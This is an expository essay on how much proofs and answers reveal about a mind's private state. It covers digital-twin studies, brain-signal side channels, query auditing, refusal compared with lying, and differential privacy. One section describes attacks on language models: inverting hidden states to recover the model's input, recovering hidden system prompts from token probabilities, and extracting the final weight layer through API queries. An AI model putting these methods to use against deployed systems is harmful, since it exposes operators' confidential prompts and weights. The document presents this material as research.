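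The participants also played five economic games for real money, in which they decided whether to share, trust or cooperate. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an average error of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predictions from demographic facts had an error of 0.27, and predictions from the interview and surveys had an error of 0.29. When the participants played again, their choices differed from their first by only 0.21, so they were not simply erratic. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them when something is at stake. This matters for proofs about minds because a party to an agreement mainly wants to know what the other side will do.

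### Why other digital twins did worse

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reported much weaker results. The study used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which more than 2,000 Americans each answered over 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. An earlier test reported that digital twins built from these answers were 72% accurate on questions held back from the same dataset, or 88% as accurate as the people themselves. That test did not compare the twins with simulations based on demographic facts alone.

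Peng and colleagues invited the participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, including attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. The twins, which used GPT-4.1, answered the same questions. Accuracy here means 1 minus the average error as a fraction of the answer scale. The correlation measures how well the twins capture differences between people.

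| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None, with random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None, with the model's ordinary answers | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The hundreds of extra answers did not make the twins statistically significantly more accurate than 14 demographic facts did. They did improve the correlation, so the twins better predicted who would give higher answers than others. But a correlation of 0.197 provides only about 0.03 bits of information per outcome. The twins' answers were also closer to the same model's answers without personal information than to the answers of the people they were imitating. None of the newer models Peng and colleagues tried, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, beat the best version of GPT-4.1, which reached a correlation of 0.232.

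Park and colleagues found the same problem when they gave Claude only demographic facts. Its answers matched those of a generic simulation, based on no particular person, 75% of the time, and those of the actual person 61% of the time. When Claude had the interview and surveys, its answers matched the generic simulation's 64% of the time and the person's 73% of the time, so the individual's information had begun to outweigh the stereotype.

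The two studies used different models, so part of the gap may reflect progress in AI. The questions also differed. Park and colleagues mostly predicted attitudes from other attitudes, while Peng and colleagues put people in new situations. The same model and interviews gave no improvement on the economic games, which suggests that this difference matters. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), which also uses Twin-2K-500, makes the related point that asking a person about more subjects does not in itself produce a faithful twin.

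Much of what people disclosed was also redundant. Peng and colleagues replaced each person's full answers, about 128,000 characters, with a summary a tenth as long, and the twins performed almost equally well. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) describes the evidence on summaries as mixed, because an earlier summary of the same dataset gave worse predictions than the full answers. How the information is organised may therefore matter as well as how much there is. A verifier gains little from additional answers that overlap with those it already has.

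### Hidden facts read from the body

Population patterns are little help in guessing an arbitrary fact, such as a randomly chosen PIN. If someone recovers such a fact more often than chance, the information must come from the person who knows it.

In *On the Feasibility of Side-Channel Attacks with Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2012), Martinovic, Davies and colleagues tried to infer private facts from the brain's electrical activity, using a cheap headset with 14 scalp sensors. The signal tends to show a distinctive peak about 300 milliseconds after a person sees something significant. They showed 28 participants a series of digits, bank cards, faces or places, and looked for the items that produced this peak. On average, the signals reduced uncertainty about the private facts by about 15% to 40%. For one random digit, which holds 3.32 bits, that would be a reduction of 0.5 to 1.3 bits.

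Lange, Massart and colleagues (2018), in *Side-channel attacks against the human brain*, measured how evidence about a person's PIN accumulates over repeated viewings. Eight people each supplied the PIN they used most, then watched a screen that showed it and five random codes 150 times each. For seven of the eight, the brain signals from each viewing gave between 0.05 and 0.17 bits of information about whether the code was the real one. After training on a person's labelled signals, the attack could pick out the real PIN from the six codes. It needed five to ten viewings of each code for the people whose signals revealed the most, and 30 to 40 for those whose signals revealed the least. The eighth person also seemed to react to one of the random codes, so the attack could not identify the real PIN.

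Identifying one of six codes takes only 2.58 bits of information, while identifying a four-digit PIN takes 13.3. Lange and colleagues conclude that partial recovery is possible but that finding a complete PIN remains hard. Without labelled signals from the target, the attack needed roughly five to ten times as much data. A model trained on one person usually failed on another, but when a model was trained on everyone except the target, it gave some information about the target for five of the seven people tested.

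The concealed information test takes a similar approach with responses such as sweating. An examiner reads out several options, and a person who recognises one of them tends to react more strongly to it. In the "searching" version, the examiner doesn't know the right answer and uses the reactions to find it.

*Detecting Concealed Information from Groups Using a Dynamic Questioning Approach* (Meijer, Bente and colleagues, 2013) tested a method in which each question depended on the reaction to the last. Twenty groups of five students planned a pretend terrorist attack by choosing one of five countries, then one of five cities in that country, then one of five streets. The examiner measured how much all five members sweated at each option and followed up the one with the strongest average reaction, if it was strong enough. The examiner needed to present only 15 options to search 125 possible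 streets.

The procedure found the country for 19 of 20 groups, the city for 13 of those 19, and the street for 7 of those 13. It therefore found the complete location for 7 groups, whereas a single random guess would be right one time in 125. It named a wrong location for four groups and reached no decision for nine. In simulations with random reactions, the same procedure chose the right option for a single question 4.2% of the time and a wrong one 17% of the time.

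An early mistake in this search makes the later steps go wrong too. For two groups, the examiner followed up the wrong city and then picked a street in it, although no street there could be right. The procedure had no later questions to catch such an error, as a good strategy for the liar game would. But it did have the advantage of averaging the reactions of five people who shared one secret, and the effects for single individuals were only moderate.

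Measurements from individuals can still reveal what they know. Meijer and colleagues describe an experiment with 12 people in which a test based on brain signals identified 21 of 36 details of a pretend attack, with no false identifications. In *The concealed information test with a continuously moving stimulus* (2024), Wolsink, Meijer and colleagues moved a dot across a map while recording 81 participants' breathing and sweating. Only those who knew the location of a planned attack showed a response as the dot passed over it. The examiner doesn't need a list of possible places, but must already know to look for a location, and the test finds only that one fact.

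### What AI systems give away

For AI systems, researchers can recover some contents exactly. When a language model reads a text, it computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, at each position. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, for the standard design of language model, different texts produce different hidden states. They also ran billions of comparisons in six models and found no two texts that produced the same states. Anyone with the hidden states and the model can therefore, in principle, work out exactly what the model was reading, and the paper gives an efficient method for doing so.

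The search is feasible because an attacker can recover the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that the hidden state at each position depends only on the text up to that point. The attacker can therefore try every possible first token, keep the one that gives the right state, and move on to the second. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token passage takes at most a million trials, while trying whole passages could take 50,000²⁰. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that this works only because the input must be text. If the input could be any list of numbers, very different inputs could give the same output.

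This recovery doesn't depend on guessing what people usually write. But it reveals the model's input, not how the model would behave in other circumstances. It also requires the hidden states, which a zero-knowledge proof would not disclose.

A model's ordinary output can reveal part of its hidden state. To choose the next token, a model multiplies its final hidden state *h*, a list of *D* numbers, by a fixed table of weights with one row for each token in its vocabulary. It then converts the results into probabilities. If tokens *i* and *j* have rows *w*ᵢ and *w*ⱼ, their probabilities satisfy

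log(*p*ᵢ / *p*ⱼ) = (*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ) · *h*.

Each ratio of probabilities is thus a weighted sum of the numbers in *h*. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) uses this to show that the probabilities of just over *D* tokens are normally enough to determine *h*, apart from an unknown linear scrambling. The method then uses the probabilities from a series of output tokens to recover a prompt hidden from the user, such as a company's private instructions to its model. In one test, it raised the share of prompts recovered exactly from 17% to 60%. It first has to learn from many other prompts, so some of its success may come from patterns it learned in how prompts are usually worded.

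Repeated queries can also expose some of the weights. Since every output comes from only *D* numbers, an attacker who collects the probabilities for more than *D* varied prompts can find *D* by counting how many of the results are independent. The attacker can also recover the final table of weights from the same data, again apart from a linear scrambling. In 2024, a team led by Nicholas Carlini extracted the final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, this way for less than $20. They found that *D* was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage.

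The final layer contains only a fraction of a model's weights, and knowing it does not show how the model will behave. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs could leak all of a closed model's weights, which would be far more serious. This is a calculation rather than a demonstrated attack, and it concerns one system that is not zero-knowledge.

### How much of a mind has anyone rebuilt?

None of these studies reconstructed a mind, or even all of one person's attitudes. Predicting single answers fairly well is much easier than getting a whole profile right. If a simulation has a 72.8% chance of getting each answer right and its errors are independent, it will get ten in a row right only about 4% of the time. Always guessing the most common answer would succeed about 0.5% of the time. The participants themselves, with a 79.5% chance of repeating each earlier answer, would repeat all ten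 only 10% of the time, so some of what the simulation misses may not be a stable part of the person.

A digital twin also doesn't show which of its answers are correct. In the census reconstruction, an attacker could calculate that only one set of records fitted a particular block's tables. A simulated person comes with no such guarantee, because many different people could have given the same interview. A verifier could use the simulation to choose promising questions, but would still need a proof to confirm each guess.

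Proofs might reveal more than these studies suggest. About a fifth of the survey answers changed within two weeks, while a sound proof about a committed state is exact. The surveys also used fixed questions, whereas a verifier could choose each question to reduce its remaining uncertainty about a particular mind. These advantages mainly apply to what the verifier asks about directly. Inferring the rest would still depend on how strongly that mind's dispositions are connected, and on knowing enough similar minds to recognise the connections.

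## Can a mind protect itself by refusing questions or fixing the list?

A mind could keep a log of everything it has proven and refuse any question whose answer, combined with the log, would expose a secret. Database researchers call this query auditing. Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* distinguishes offline auditing, which checks a finished series of answers for leaks, from online auditing, which decides on each question as it arrives. A mind needs online auditing because it cannot take back a proof.

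Spotting a dangerous combination can be difficult. In one of Shmatikov's examples, someone learns three facts about the hidden values *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*:

*x* + *y* + *w* = 1, *y* + *z* = 1 and *x* + *z* = 1.

Many combinations fit if the values can be any numbers, but only one fits if each value must be 1 for yes or 0 for no. The last two equations make *x* and *y* equal, and they cannot both be 1 because the first total would then exceed 1. So *x* and *y* are 0 and *w* and *z* are 1, which means three counts that look harmless have revealed four dispositions.

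Jon Kleinberg, Christos Papadimitriou and Prabhakar Raghavan proved in 2000 that this kind of check is coNP-complete for yes/no data, so no known method can quickly decide in every case whether a set of counts gives away an entry. They also found a quick, conservative test. It checks for pairs of dispositions, one that the mind has and one that it lacks, where every question so far has counted both or neither. Swapping the two would change none of the answers, so the verifier cannot tell which one the mind has. If every disposition belongs to such a pair, the verifier cannot determine any of them from the counts. But many safe sets of questions fail the test, so a mind that relied on it would refuse questions it could have safely answered.

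### How a refusal can give the secret away

A mind that refuses whenever the true answer would expose a secret can still leak secrets through its refusals, even with unlimited computing power. Suppose it has five different private numbers and has proven that the largest is 10. The verifier now asks for the largest of the first four. If the fifth number is 10, the true answer is below 10 and would expose the fifth number, so the mind refuses. If one of the first four is 10, the mind answers 10, because that doesn't pin down any of the numbers. A verifier who knows the rule can therefore conclude from a refusal that the fifth number is 10.

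Shmatikov credits Kobbi Nissim with an example in which a refusal exposes all the data. Three numbers add up to 15, and the auditor refuses to give the largest. If the largest were more than 5, many combinations would fit and the auditor would have answered, so all three numbers must be 5.

A refusal can also combine with a later answer to reveal protected information. In another of Nissim's examples, several numbers lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor must not let anyone narrow one of them to a range 1 wide. It refuses to give the sum of the first two numbers, which reveals that both are between 0 and 1 or both are between 99 and 100. It then discloses that the second and third numbers add up to 50, which would be harmless without the earlier refusal. But the second number can't be close to 100 if the sum is 50, so it is at most 1, and the third is between 49 and 50.

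*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) proposes that the auditor decide whether to answer from the log and the new question, without looking at the secret. It refuses if any answer that fits the log would expose something. With the five numbers, an answer below 10 is possible and would expose the fifth, so the mind refuses no matter which number is 10. The verifier could have predicted this refusal, so it learns nothing from it. A simulator that has never seen the secret could make the same decisions, which is the same reasoning used for zero-knowledge proofs.

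This also lets the verifier check that the mind is following its rule. If the mind refuses a question the rule allows, the verifier knows the mind has some other reason for refusing. So the mind has to answer every permitted question, even those it would rather avoid.

In *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat*, the auditor instead computes everything that each refusal reveals and accounts for it in later decisions. In the example with numbers from 0 to 100, the auditor would have detected that an answer of 50 would expose the third number.

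### The harmless answers that are lost

A mind that uses simulatable refusal has to withhold many harmless answers. If each of the five numbers is equally likely to be the largest, giving the largest of the first four would expose the fifth only one time in five, but the mind has to refuse every time.

With yes/no data, an auditor that looks only at the log and tolerates no risk of exposure has to refuse every count that the verifier could not already work out. Suppose a verifier asks how many of 100 dispositions a mind has. The answer could be 100, which would expose all of them. Shmatikov points out that any count of yes/no entries carries this risk, and suggests that the auditor should therefore consider the actual values, but then its refusals may leak them again.

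Kenthapadi and colleagues also proposed a weaker standard that tolerates a small risk. The auditor generates many random secrets that fit the log, works out the answer for each, and refuses only if too many of these answers would greatly change the verifier's beliefs. If the 100 dispositions are independent and each has an even chance of being present, a count of 0 or 100 is too unlikely to justify refusing on its own, though answering would still expose a mind that has all 100.

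### A limit on the verifier's chance of guessing

Mardziel limits a verifier's chance of guessing a secret, because a rule that only prevents certainty would let the verifier become 99% sure of it. The mind keeps a model of what each verifier believes, and before answering a question it works out what the verifier would believe after each possible answer. If any of these answers would raise the chance of a correct guess above the limit, the mind refuses. Mardziel proves that a verifier who starts within the limit stays within it, if the mind's model of the verifier's beliefs is correct and the verifier has no other source of information.

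The limit can differ between facts. In one of Mardziel's examples, a user lets a site have up to a 1 in 5 chance of guessing the user's birth date, but only a 1 in 100 chance of guessing the birth date, postcode and gender together. A limit of 1 gives a verifier full access to a fact.

Suppose the website that asks whether a user's birthday falls in the next seven days must have at most a 1/5 chance of guessing the day. On day 100, the user answers, because even a yes would raise that chance only to 1/7. On day 101, one of the two possible answers would reveal the exact day, whichever answer the user gave the day before. Every user must therefore refuse, whatever their birthday.

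The table shows the worst result of a second question if the site asks it later and the user has refused everything in between:

| Day of the second question | After a yes on day 100 | After a no on day 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1, refuse | 1, refuse |
| 102 | 1/2, refuse | 1/2, refuse |
| 103 | 1/3, refuse | 1/3, refuse |
| 104 | 1/3, refuse | 1/4, refuse |
| 105 | 1/2, refuse | 1/5, answer |
| 106 | 1, refuse | 1/6, answer |
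| 107 | 1/7, answer | 1/7, answer |

After answering yes on day 100, the user can never again answer a question that would help the site narrow down the day. Any such question splits the seven remaining days into two groups, one with at most three days. The user can answer on day 107 only because the site already knows the answer is no.

The table also shows why it helps to decide on one question at a time. If the user had to approve the questions for days 100 and 105 in advance, they would have to refuse the pair, because two yeses would leave only days 105 and 106. A user who keeps a log can answer the second question if the first answer was no.

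The limit has to apply to the worst answer, not the average. A rule based on the average would allow the questions on both day 100 and day 101, because they give the site an average chance of only 4 in 365 of guessing the day.

Working out every possible result is slow for complicated secrets, so *Anosy* (Guria, Vazou and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that uses approximations. In its example, an app asks whether a user is within 100 units of a point on a map, counting horizontal and vertical distance together. The user's policy requires that more than 100 possible locations always remain. This allows the app to ask about (200, 200) and then (300, 200). It does not allow the app to learn that the user is near both (200, 200) and (400, 200), because the only possible location would then be (300, 200).

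A yes to the first question leaves 20,201 possible locations in the shape of a diamond. Anosy counts only the 6,837 in a rectangle inside the diamond, which is simpler and never overstates how many remain. This is safe, but it uses up the allowance sooner than necessary. In tests on series of questions, Anosy allowed at most 7 answers before detecting a violation when it used a single rectangle, and up to 14 when it could combine several.

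### When the mind misjudges the verifier

The guarantee fails if the verifier knows more than the mind assumes. In the birthday example, a site with the right background knowledge can work out the exact day from a yes that leaves most sites with seven possible days. If the mind had published its rule and the prior it assumed, the site could predict its refusals, so they would still reveal nothing, but its answers would reveal more than it intended.

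Mardziel suggests applying the limit to several possible priors. This reduces the risk, but each additional prior gives the mind more reasons to refuse, and a mind that allowed for every prior within the limit could answer nothing useful. For almost any question about the birthday, a site could already have narrowed the date to six days, only one of which would produce a yes. Its chance of guessing the birthday would be 1/6, which is within the limit, but a yes would reveal the exact day.

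Verifiers can also get around a limit by pooling their answers. Suppose a user born on day 100 of the year keeps a separate log for each of two sites. The first site asks on day 100 and gets a yes, which leaves seven possible birthdays. The second asks on day 101 and gets a no, which leaves 358. Each answer is within the limit, but the two together reveal the user's birthday.

Mardziel's simplest remedy is to keep one log for all verifiers, as if they shared everything. The user would then refuse the second site, even if the two sites had never communicated. Mardziel also considers keeping the separate logs alongside the shared one and refusing if confidence would exceed the limit in either. Some answers make a verifier less confident, so a verifier who hasn't seen them could be above the limit even when the figure in the shared log is lower.

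With a shared log, refusals can again reveal earlier answers. According to the table, a user who said yes to the first site on day 100 must refuse on day 105, and a user who said no may answer. If the second site knows that the first site asked on day 100 but not what the answer was, it can work out the answer from whether the user refuses on day 105, even though the guessing chance stays within 1/5. To prevent this, the mind would have to let every verifier see the whole log or decide whether to answer each verifier without using answers that verifier hasn't seen.

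### Refusing compared with lying

A database can also protect a secret by giving a false answer. Research on controlled query evaluation compares lying with refusing to answer. Biskup and Weibert, in *Confidentiality Policies for Controlled Query Evaluation*, trace the field to two early proposals. Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet studied refusal in 1983, and Bonatti, Kraus and Subrahmanian later studied lying. Biskup and Bonatti (2002), in *Confidentiality Policies and Their Enforcement for Controlled Query Evaluation*, put refusal, lying and a combination of the two into one framework.

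The owner of the database lists the statements that a user must never learn are true, such as "this job applicant has cancer." The user may still learn that such a statement is false. A program called a censor keeps a log of what the user knows and checks whether each new answer, together with the log, would logically imply one of the listed statements.

A censor that can protect a secret only by refusing to answer must refuse whenever either a yes or a no would reveal it. If it refused only when the answer was yes, the user would know that a refusal means yes. The same applies to a mind that can prove only true statements. If it refuses to prove "my price is under 450" only when the statement is false, its refusal reveals that the price is at least 450.

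A mind may also have no settled answer, and admitting this can be revealing. Biskup and Weibert give the example of Jim, who secretly goes to a football match when he is supposed to be doing housework. He has to hide from his wife both the result and the fact that he knows it. Similarly, a mind that proves it has not decided whether to renew a contract reveals that it may leave. Biskup and Weibert's *Refusal in Incomplete Databases* presents a censor for databases that can answer "I don't know". The censor must refuse in three kinds of case where the answer would be harmless, and they prove that no safe censor of this type can manage with fewer.

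Lying seems less conspicuous than refusing, but lies have to be consistent with each other. Suppose a mind wants to hide that it has offers from firms A and B. A verifier asks whether it has an offer from either firm, and the mind truthfully says yes, since this doesn't show which firm made an offer. The verifier then asks about A. A yes reveals the offer from A, and a no implies an offer from B. Biskup, Seiler and Weibert, in *Controlled Query Evaluation and Inference-free View Updates*, explain that a lying censor avoids this problem by also protecting the statement that at least one of the secrets is true. The mind should therefore have answered no to the first question.

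Lying can also distort more answers than necessary. *For Unknown Secrecies Refusal is Better Than Lying* (Biskup, 2000) found that when users don't know which facts are secret, refusal can protect the same secrets while giving more useful answers. Biskup and Weibert describe a combined method that replaces a harmful answer with a harmless false one, and refuses only when every available answer would expose a secret.

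A mind that gives sound proofs can't use lying or the combined method, because it can't prove a false answer. It could lie without a proof, but a verifier can insist on one, so only refusal is left. Biskup and Weibert point out that refusal has an advantage for the person asking, because every answer that person does get is true. Their example is doctors and nurses who need reliable information to choose a treatment.

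Another problem with refusal is that what a mind reveals can depend on the order of the questions. Suppose a user is willing to reveal the month of their birthday or the day of the month, but not both. A verifier will get whichever one it asks for first and be refused the other. AIhub's *Enhancing controlled query evaluation through epistemic policies* (2024) describes a stricter rule, under which the system gives an answer only if it belongs to every largest possible set of safe disclosures. The month is missing from one such set and the day from the other, so the system would reveal neither. The order no longer matters, but the system withholds an answer it could have given safely.

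### What a fixed list guarantees

A mind can avoid most of these problems by publishing a list of statements and never proving or disproving anything else. Suppose a seller's lowest price is a whole number from 400 to 499, and the list has only three statements: that the price is under 425, under 450 and under 475. These statements divide the prices into four groups:

- 400 to 424
- 425 to 449
- 450 to 474
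- 475 to 499

Two prices in the same group, such as 430 and 440, make exactly the same statements true. The seller therefore gives the same proofs for both, in whatever order the verifier asks. If the proofs are zero-knowledge, they contain no other clue. Repeating the questions, adapting them to earlier answers or pooling the answers of a thousand verifiers makes no difference. For any two secrets *s* and *t* in the same group,

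posterior(*s*) / posterior(*t*) = prior(*s*) / prior(*t*).

So if the verifier initially thought 430 was twice as likely as 440, it will still think so after seeing every proof on the list. Guria and colleagues call such groups indistinguishability sets.

The whole list can reveal, at most, which group contains the secret. With four groups, that is at most 2 bits on average, and exactly 2 bits here if all the prices are equally likely. The mind can enforce this limit without keeping a log or knowing who is asking. Its refusals reveal nothing, because it refuses every question that is not on the list, whatever its secret is.

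Some minds can lose more than the average. If the thresholds are 410, 450 and 475, the average loss falls to 1.86 bits, but a seller whose price is under 410 can lose 3.32 bits. The list therefore needs to avoid thresholds that create small groups, because the minds in those groups reveal the most.

A fixed list of statements strongly protects a mind only if the list is short or its statements overlap heavily. Twenty thresholds on one scale sort minds into 21 groups, because each threshold adds one group. But 20 statements about unrelated traits can sort them into 2²⁰ groups, or more than a million, which could be enough to identify one mind among all those in existence.

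The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The secret must not change, because a change from one group to another can reveal much more than either group does.
- The mind must not choose the list to suit its secret. If a seller offers to prove only that its price is at least 430 and under 431, the list itself gives the price away.
- The mind must not reveal the secret in other ways. If the seller accepts an offer of 432, the buyer learns that its price is no higher than that, although no statement on the list says so.

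The verifier's outside knowledge still matters. A buyer who already knows that the price is either 430 or 460 can learn which from the threshold at 450. The list guarantees only that the proofs will not help anyone distinguish between prices in the same group.

### Age checks on driving licences

Digital driving licences already use fixed lists. ISO/IEC's *Personal identification* (2020), a draft of the international standard for licences on mobile phones, lets the issuing authority include statements that the holder is over particular ages. A verifier can ask about any age from 0 to 99. The licence returns the lowest listed age at or above the one requested for which the statement is true. It should return "false" for a listed age only if the verifier asked about exactly that age. The final standard came out in 2021, so licences now in use may follow a different rule.

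Suppose a licence lists the ages 18, 21 and 65. If a bar asks a 30-year-old whether they are over 20, the licence shows that they are over 21. If a shop asks a 70-year-old whether they are over 25, the licence shows that they are over 65, which is much more than the shop needed to know. A fixed list can therefore make a single answer more revealing. But a verifier that asks about all 100 ages still learns only whether the holder is under 18, 18 to 20, 21 to 64, or at least 65.

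The protection depends on which ages the authority lists. If it listed every age from 0 to 99, a verifier could find almost anyone's exact age with at most seven questions. The Danish Agency for Digital Government's *Implementing age verification with Danish digital identity wallet DKTB* describes a proof of age that covers ages such as 13, 15, 16 and 18. These four ages divide people into five groups. Adults reveal only that they are at least 18, but someone who proves they are at least 15 but under 16 reveals their exact age in years.

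The draft standard also limits what a verifier can learn from birthdays. The licence gives the holder's age as of the date its signed data became valid, not the date of the check. If the authority renews the data once a month, a site that asks every day whether someone is over 21 can narrow their date of birth only to about a month. But people who have just turned 21 can't prove it until the next renewal.

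### Proving a conclusion without its grounds

A good list contains the conclusions that verifiers need and leaves out the facts that support them. Suppose a client will hire any mind that has at least one of three qualifications. The client thinks that each has an even chance and that they are unrelated. The table shows how much different proofs would reveal:

| What the mind proves | Prior probability | Bits revealed |
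|---|---|---|
| It has at least one of the three | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| It has the first | 1/2 | 1 |
| It has at least two of the three | 1/2 | 1 |
| It has the first and the second | 1/4 | 2 |
| It has all three | 1/8 | 3 |
| It has the first, the second and the third, in separate proofs | 1/8 | 3 |

A mind that qualifies because of its first qualification reveals 1 bit by proving that it has that qualification, but only 0.19 bits by proving that it has at least one. More generally, a conclusion is true whenever the facts that imply it are true, so it is at least as probable as those facts, and proving it reveals no more bits than proving them. It reveals fewer if the conclusion could also have been true for another reason.

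Combining facts with "and" gives no such protection when all of them are true. Proving "all three hold" reveals exactly as much as three separate proofs, because it means that each one holds. Combining them does help a mind that lacks at least one of the three qualifications. Proving that it doesn't have all three reveals 0.19 bits, while answering about each one would reveal 3 bits and show which ones are missing.

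The list must not include both the conclusion and the separate facts. If a mind proves that it has at least one of three qualifications, and then that it lacks the first and second, the client knows that it has the third.

Negotiators often need to know only whether a deal is possible. Mardziel studies secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that lets parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. A buyer and seller could use it to check whether the seller's lowest price is below the buyer's limit. If the limit is 480 and the seller's lowest price is equally likely to be any whole number from 400 to 499, a yes gives the buyer only 0.32 bits of information about that price. But if the buyer enters 401, a yes reveals that the price is 400.

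Mardziel points out that neither party can be sure how much the other learns, because this depends on the other's secret input. A cautious seller would have to allow for a buyer who enters 401, so would refuse the comparison. The seller could accept it if the system allowed buyers to enter only 425, 450 or 475, since at least 25 prices would then always remain possible. But a buyer whose real limit is 440 would have to enter 425, and would miss a deal with a seller who would have accepted 430.

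## Can noise and a privacy budget bound the total?

A fixed list of questions has to be short, and each answer is still exact. Another approach adds a little noise to each answer and counts it against a privacy budget. The verifier can then ask any question until the budget runs out.

Since the 1960s, survey researchers have asked about embarrassing or illegal behaviour using a method called randomized response, which Dwork and Roth (2014) describe in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*. Each respondent secretly tosses a coin and tells the truth if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the respondent tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. People whose true answer is yes say "yes" three times in four, and people whose true answer is no say it one time in four. A "yes" doesn't prove that a respondent engaged in the behaviour, but the researchers can still estimate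 how common it is. If a fraction *p* of people engage in it, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + *p*/2.

Differential privacy makes this kind of protection precise. Imagine two versions of a mind that differ in one protected item, such as a single trait. A method of answering is ε-differentially private if every possible output *o* satisfies

Pr[*o* from the first version] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*o* from the second version],

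and the same holds with the versions exchanged. In the coin method the two probabilities differ by a factor of 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. For any other ε, a mind can answer a yes/no question by giving the true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the false one otherwise:

| ε | Chance that the answer is true | Largest change in the verifier's odds | Average bits revealed, from an even prior |
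|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1-fold | 0.002 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7-fold | 0.16 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 20-fold | 0.73 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 99-fold | 0.92 |

The odds are the probability that the mind has the trait divided by the probability that it does not. If a verifier thinks there is a 0.1% chance that the mind has a trait, a "yes" at ε = 1 raises that to 0.27%, and a "yes" at ε = 4.6 raises it to 9%. The limit on the change in odds depends only on the mind's random choices, so the mind doesn't have to estimate what the verifier believed beforehand. The verifier cannot increase ε by analysing the answer further.

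### Why exact proofs have no finite price

Suppose one version of a mind has a trait and another lacks it. The first can always prove it has the trait, but the second almost never can, because the proof system is sound. The ratio between these probabilities is so large that no practical privacy budget ε covers the proof.

Vague statements have the same problem. We can show this by applying a general argument from Dwork and Roth to minds. If a statement is true of one possible mind and false of another, we can turn the first into the second by changing one item at a time, and at some step a single change must make the statement false. For example, a proof that a mind has between 40 and 50 of 100 dispositions distinguishes a mind that has 50 from one that has 51.

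A proof can have an infinite ε and still reveal little. Proving a statement that the verifier already thought 99% likely has an infinite ε, because it completely rules out some minds. For a fixed list, ε is practically zero for two secrets in the same group and infinite for two secrets in different groups. A budget measured in ε is therefore not useful for ordinary zero-knowledge proofs. To use such a budget, the mind must add noise to the answers themselves.

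Counts can often tolerate noise better than yes/no answers. Changing one disposition changes a count by at most 1, so a mind can protect each disposition by adding Laplace noise, a random positive or negative number with an average size of 1/ε. At ε = 0.1 the average error is 10, and about one error in 20 exceeds 30. Errors of that size would badly distort a count of 100 dispositions but hardly affect a count of 10,000. The mind can also publish counts for many groups without using more of its privacy budget than a single count would, if no disposition belongs to more than one group.

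### How the costs add up

When a mind gives two answers with independent noise, the probability of the pair is the product of their separate probabilities. The ratios multiply, so the costs add:

total ε = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_*k*.

This rule is called basic composition. A hundred answers at ε = 0.1 add up to a total ε of 10, which allows the verifier's odds to change by a factor of about 22,000. Adam Smith notes in *Advanced Composition* (2025) that no better general rule is possible if the guarantee must hold without exception.

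But a loss of 10 is extremely unlikely. Suppose all 100 answers are about the same trait. Each is true with probability 52.5%, and each false answer cancels the evidence from a true one. The total reaches 10 only if all 100 are true, which has a probability of about 1 in 10²⁸. On average, true answers outnumber false ones by five, so the total is only 0.5.

Advanced composition gives a lower total by accepting a small probability δ that the loss is higher. For *k* answers that each cost ε,

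total ε = ε√(2*k* ln(1/δ)) + *k*ε(e^ε − 1).

With 100 answers at ε = 0.1 and a failure probability of one in a million, the two terms are 5.26 and 1.05, so the total is about 6.3 instead of 10. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues, 2022) gives a tighter formula that divides the second term by e^ε + 1, which reduces the total to about 5.8.

The advanced formula lowers the total most when there are many answers, each with a small ε, because its first term grows only with the square root of *k*. For ten thousand answers at ε = 0.01, simple addition gives a total of 100 and the advanced formula gives about 6.3. For fewer than 35 answers at ε = 0.1, simple addition gives the lower total.

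A total of 6.3 is still high, since it allows the odds to change about 550-fold. To keep the total for 100 answers to 1, with the same failure probability, the mind could spend only about 0.018 on each answer, which would then be true about 50.5% of the time. *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) points out that spending more of a budget on one part of a system makes that part more accurate but leaves less for the others, so the designer has to decide which parts matter most. A mind would similarly do better to answer a few important questions fairly accurately than a hundred almost at random.

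The failure probability δ also needs to be chosen carefully, because a failure can mean complete disclosure. In *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) describe a version of randomized response that openly reveals the truth with probability δ and otherwise adds noise as usual, which satisfies the definition. If δ is one in a million, a mind with a million memories could satisfy the definition by publishing one memory chosen at random.

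### Questions and costs chosen along the way

Both formulas hold even if the verifier chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. With exact answers, choosing questions this way reduced the number of threshold questions needed to find a price from 1,023 to ten. With noisy answers, it can still help the verifier ask more useful questions, but it cannot raise the loss above the calculated total.

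We can see why by comparing how likely two versions of the mind are to produce the same series of answers. Given the same earlier answers, the verifier chooses its next question in the same way for both versions, so its choices don't help distinguish them. Whatever it asks, the two versions' probabilities of giving any particular answer differ by at most a factor of e^ε. Multiplying these factors gives basic composition. For advanced composition, Dwork and Roth also use the fact that the average loss from each answer is small, whatever came before it, so a long run of large losses is unlikely.

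Rogers and colleagues point out that the number of questions and the privacy loss allowed for each must be fixed in advance, a condition researchers had often overlooked. In practice, a verifier may want to continue until it is satisfied, or to allow more loss on a question that turns out to matter. Their paper introduces two tools for these cases. A privacy filter ends the questioning before the total loss can exceed a preset budget. A privacy odometer needs no preset budget and reports an upper limit on the loss so far.

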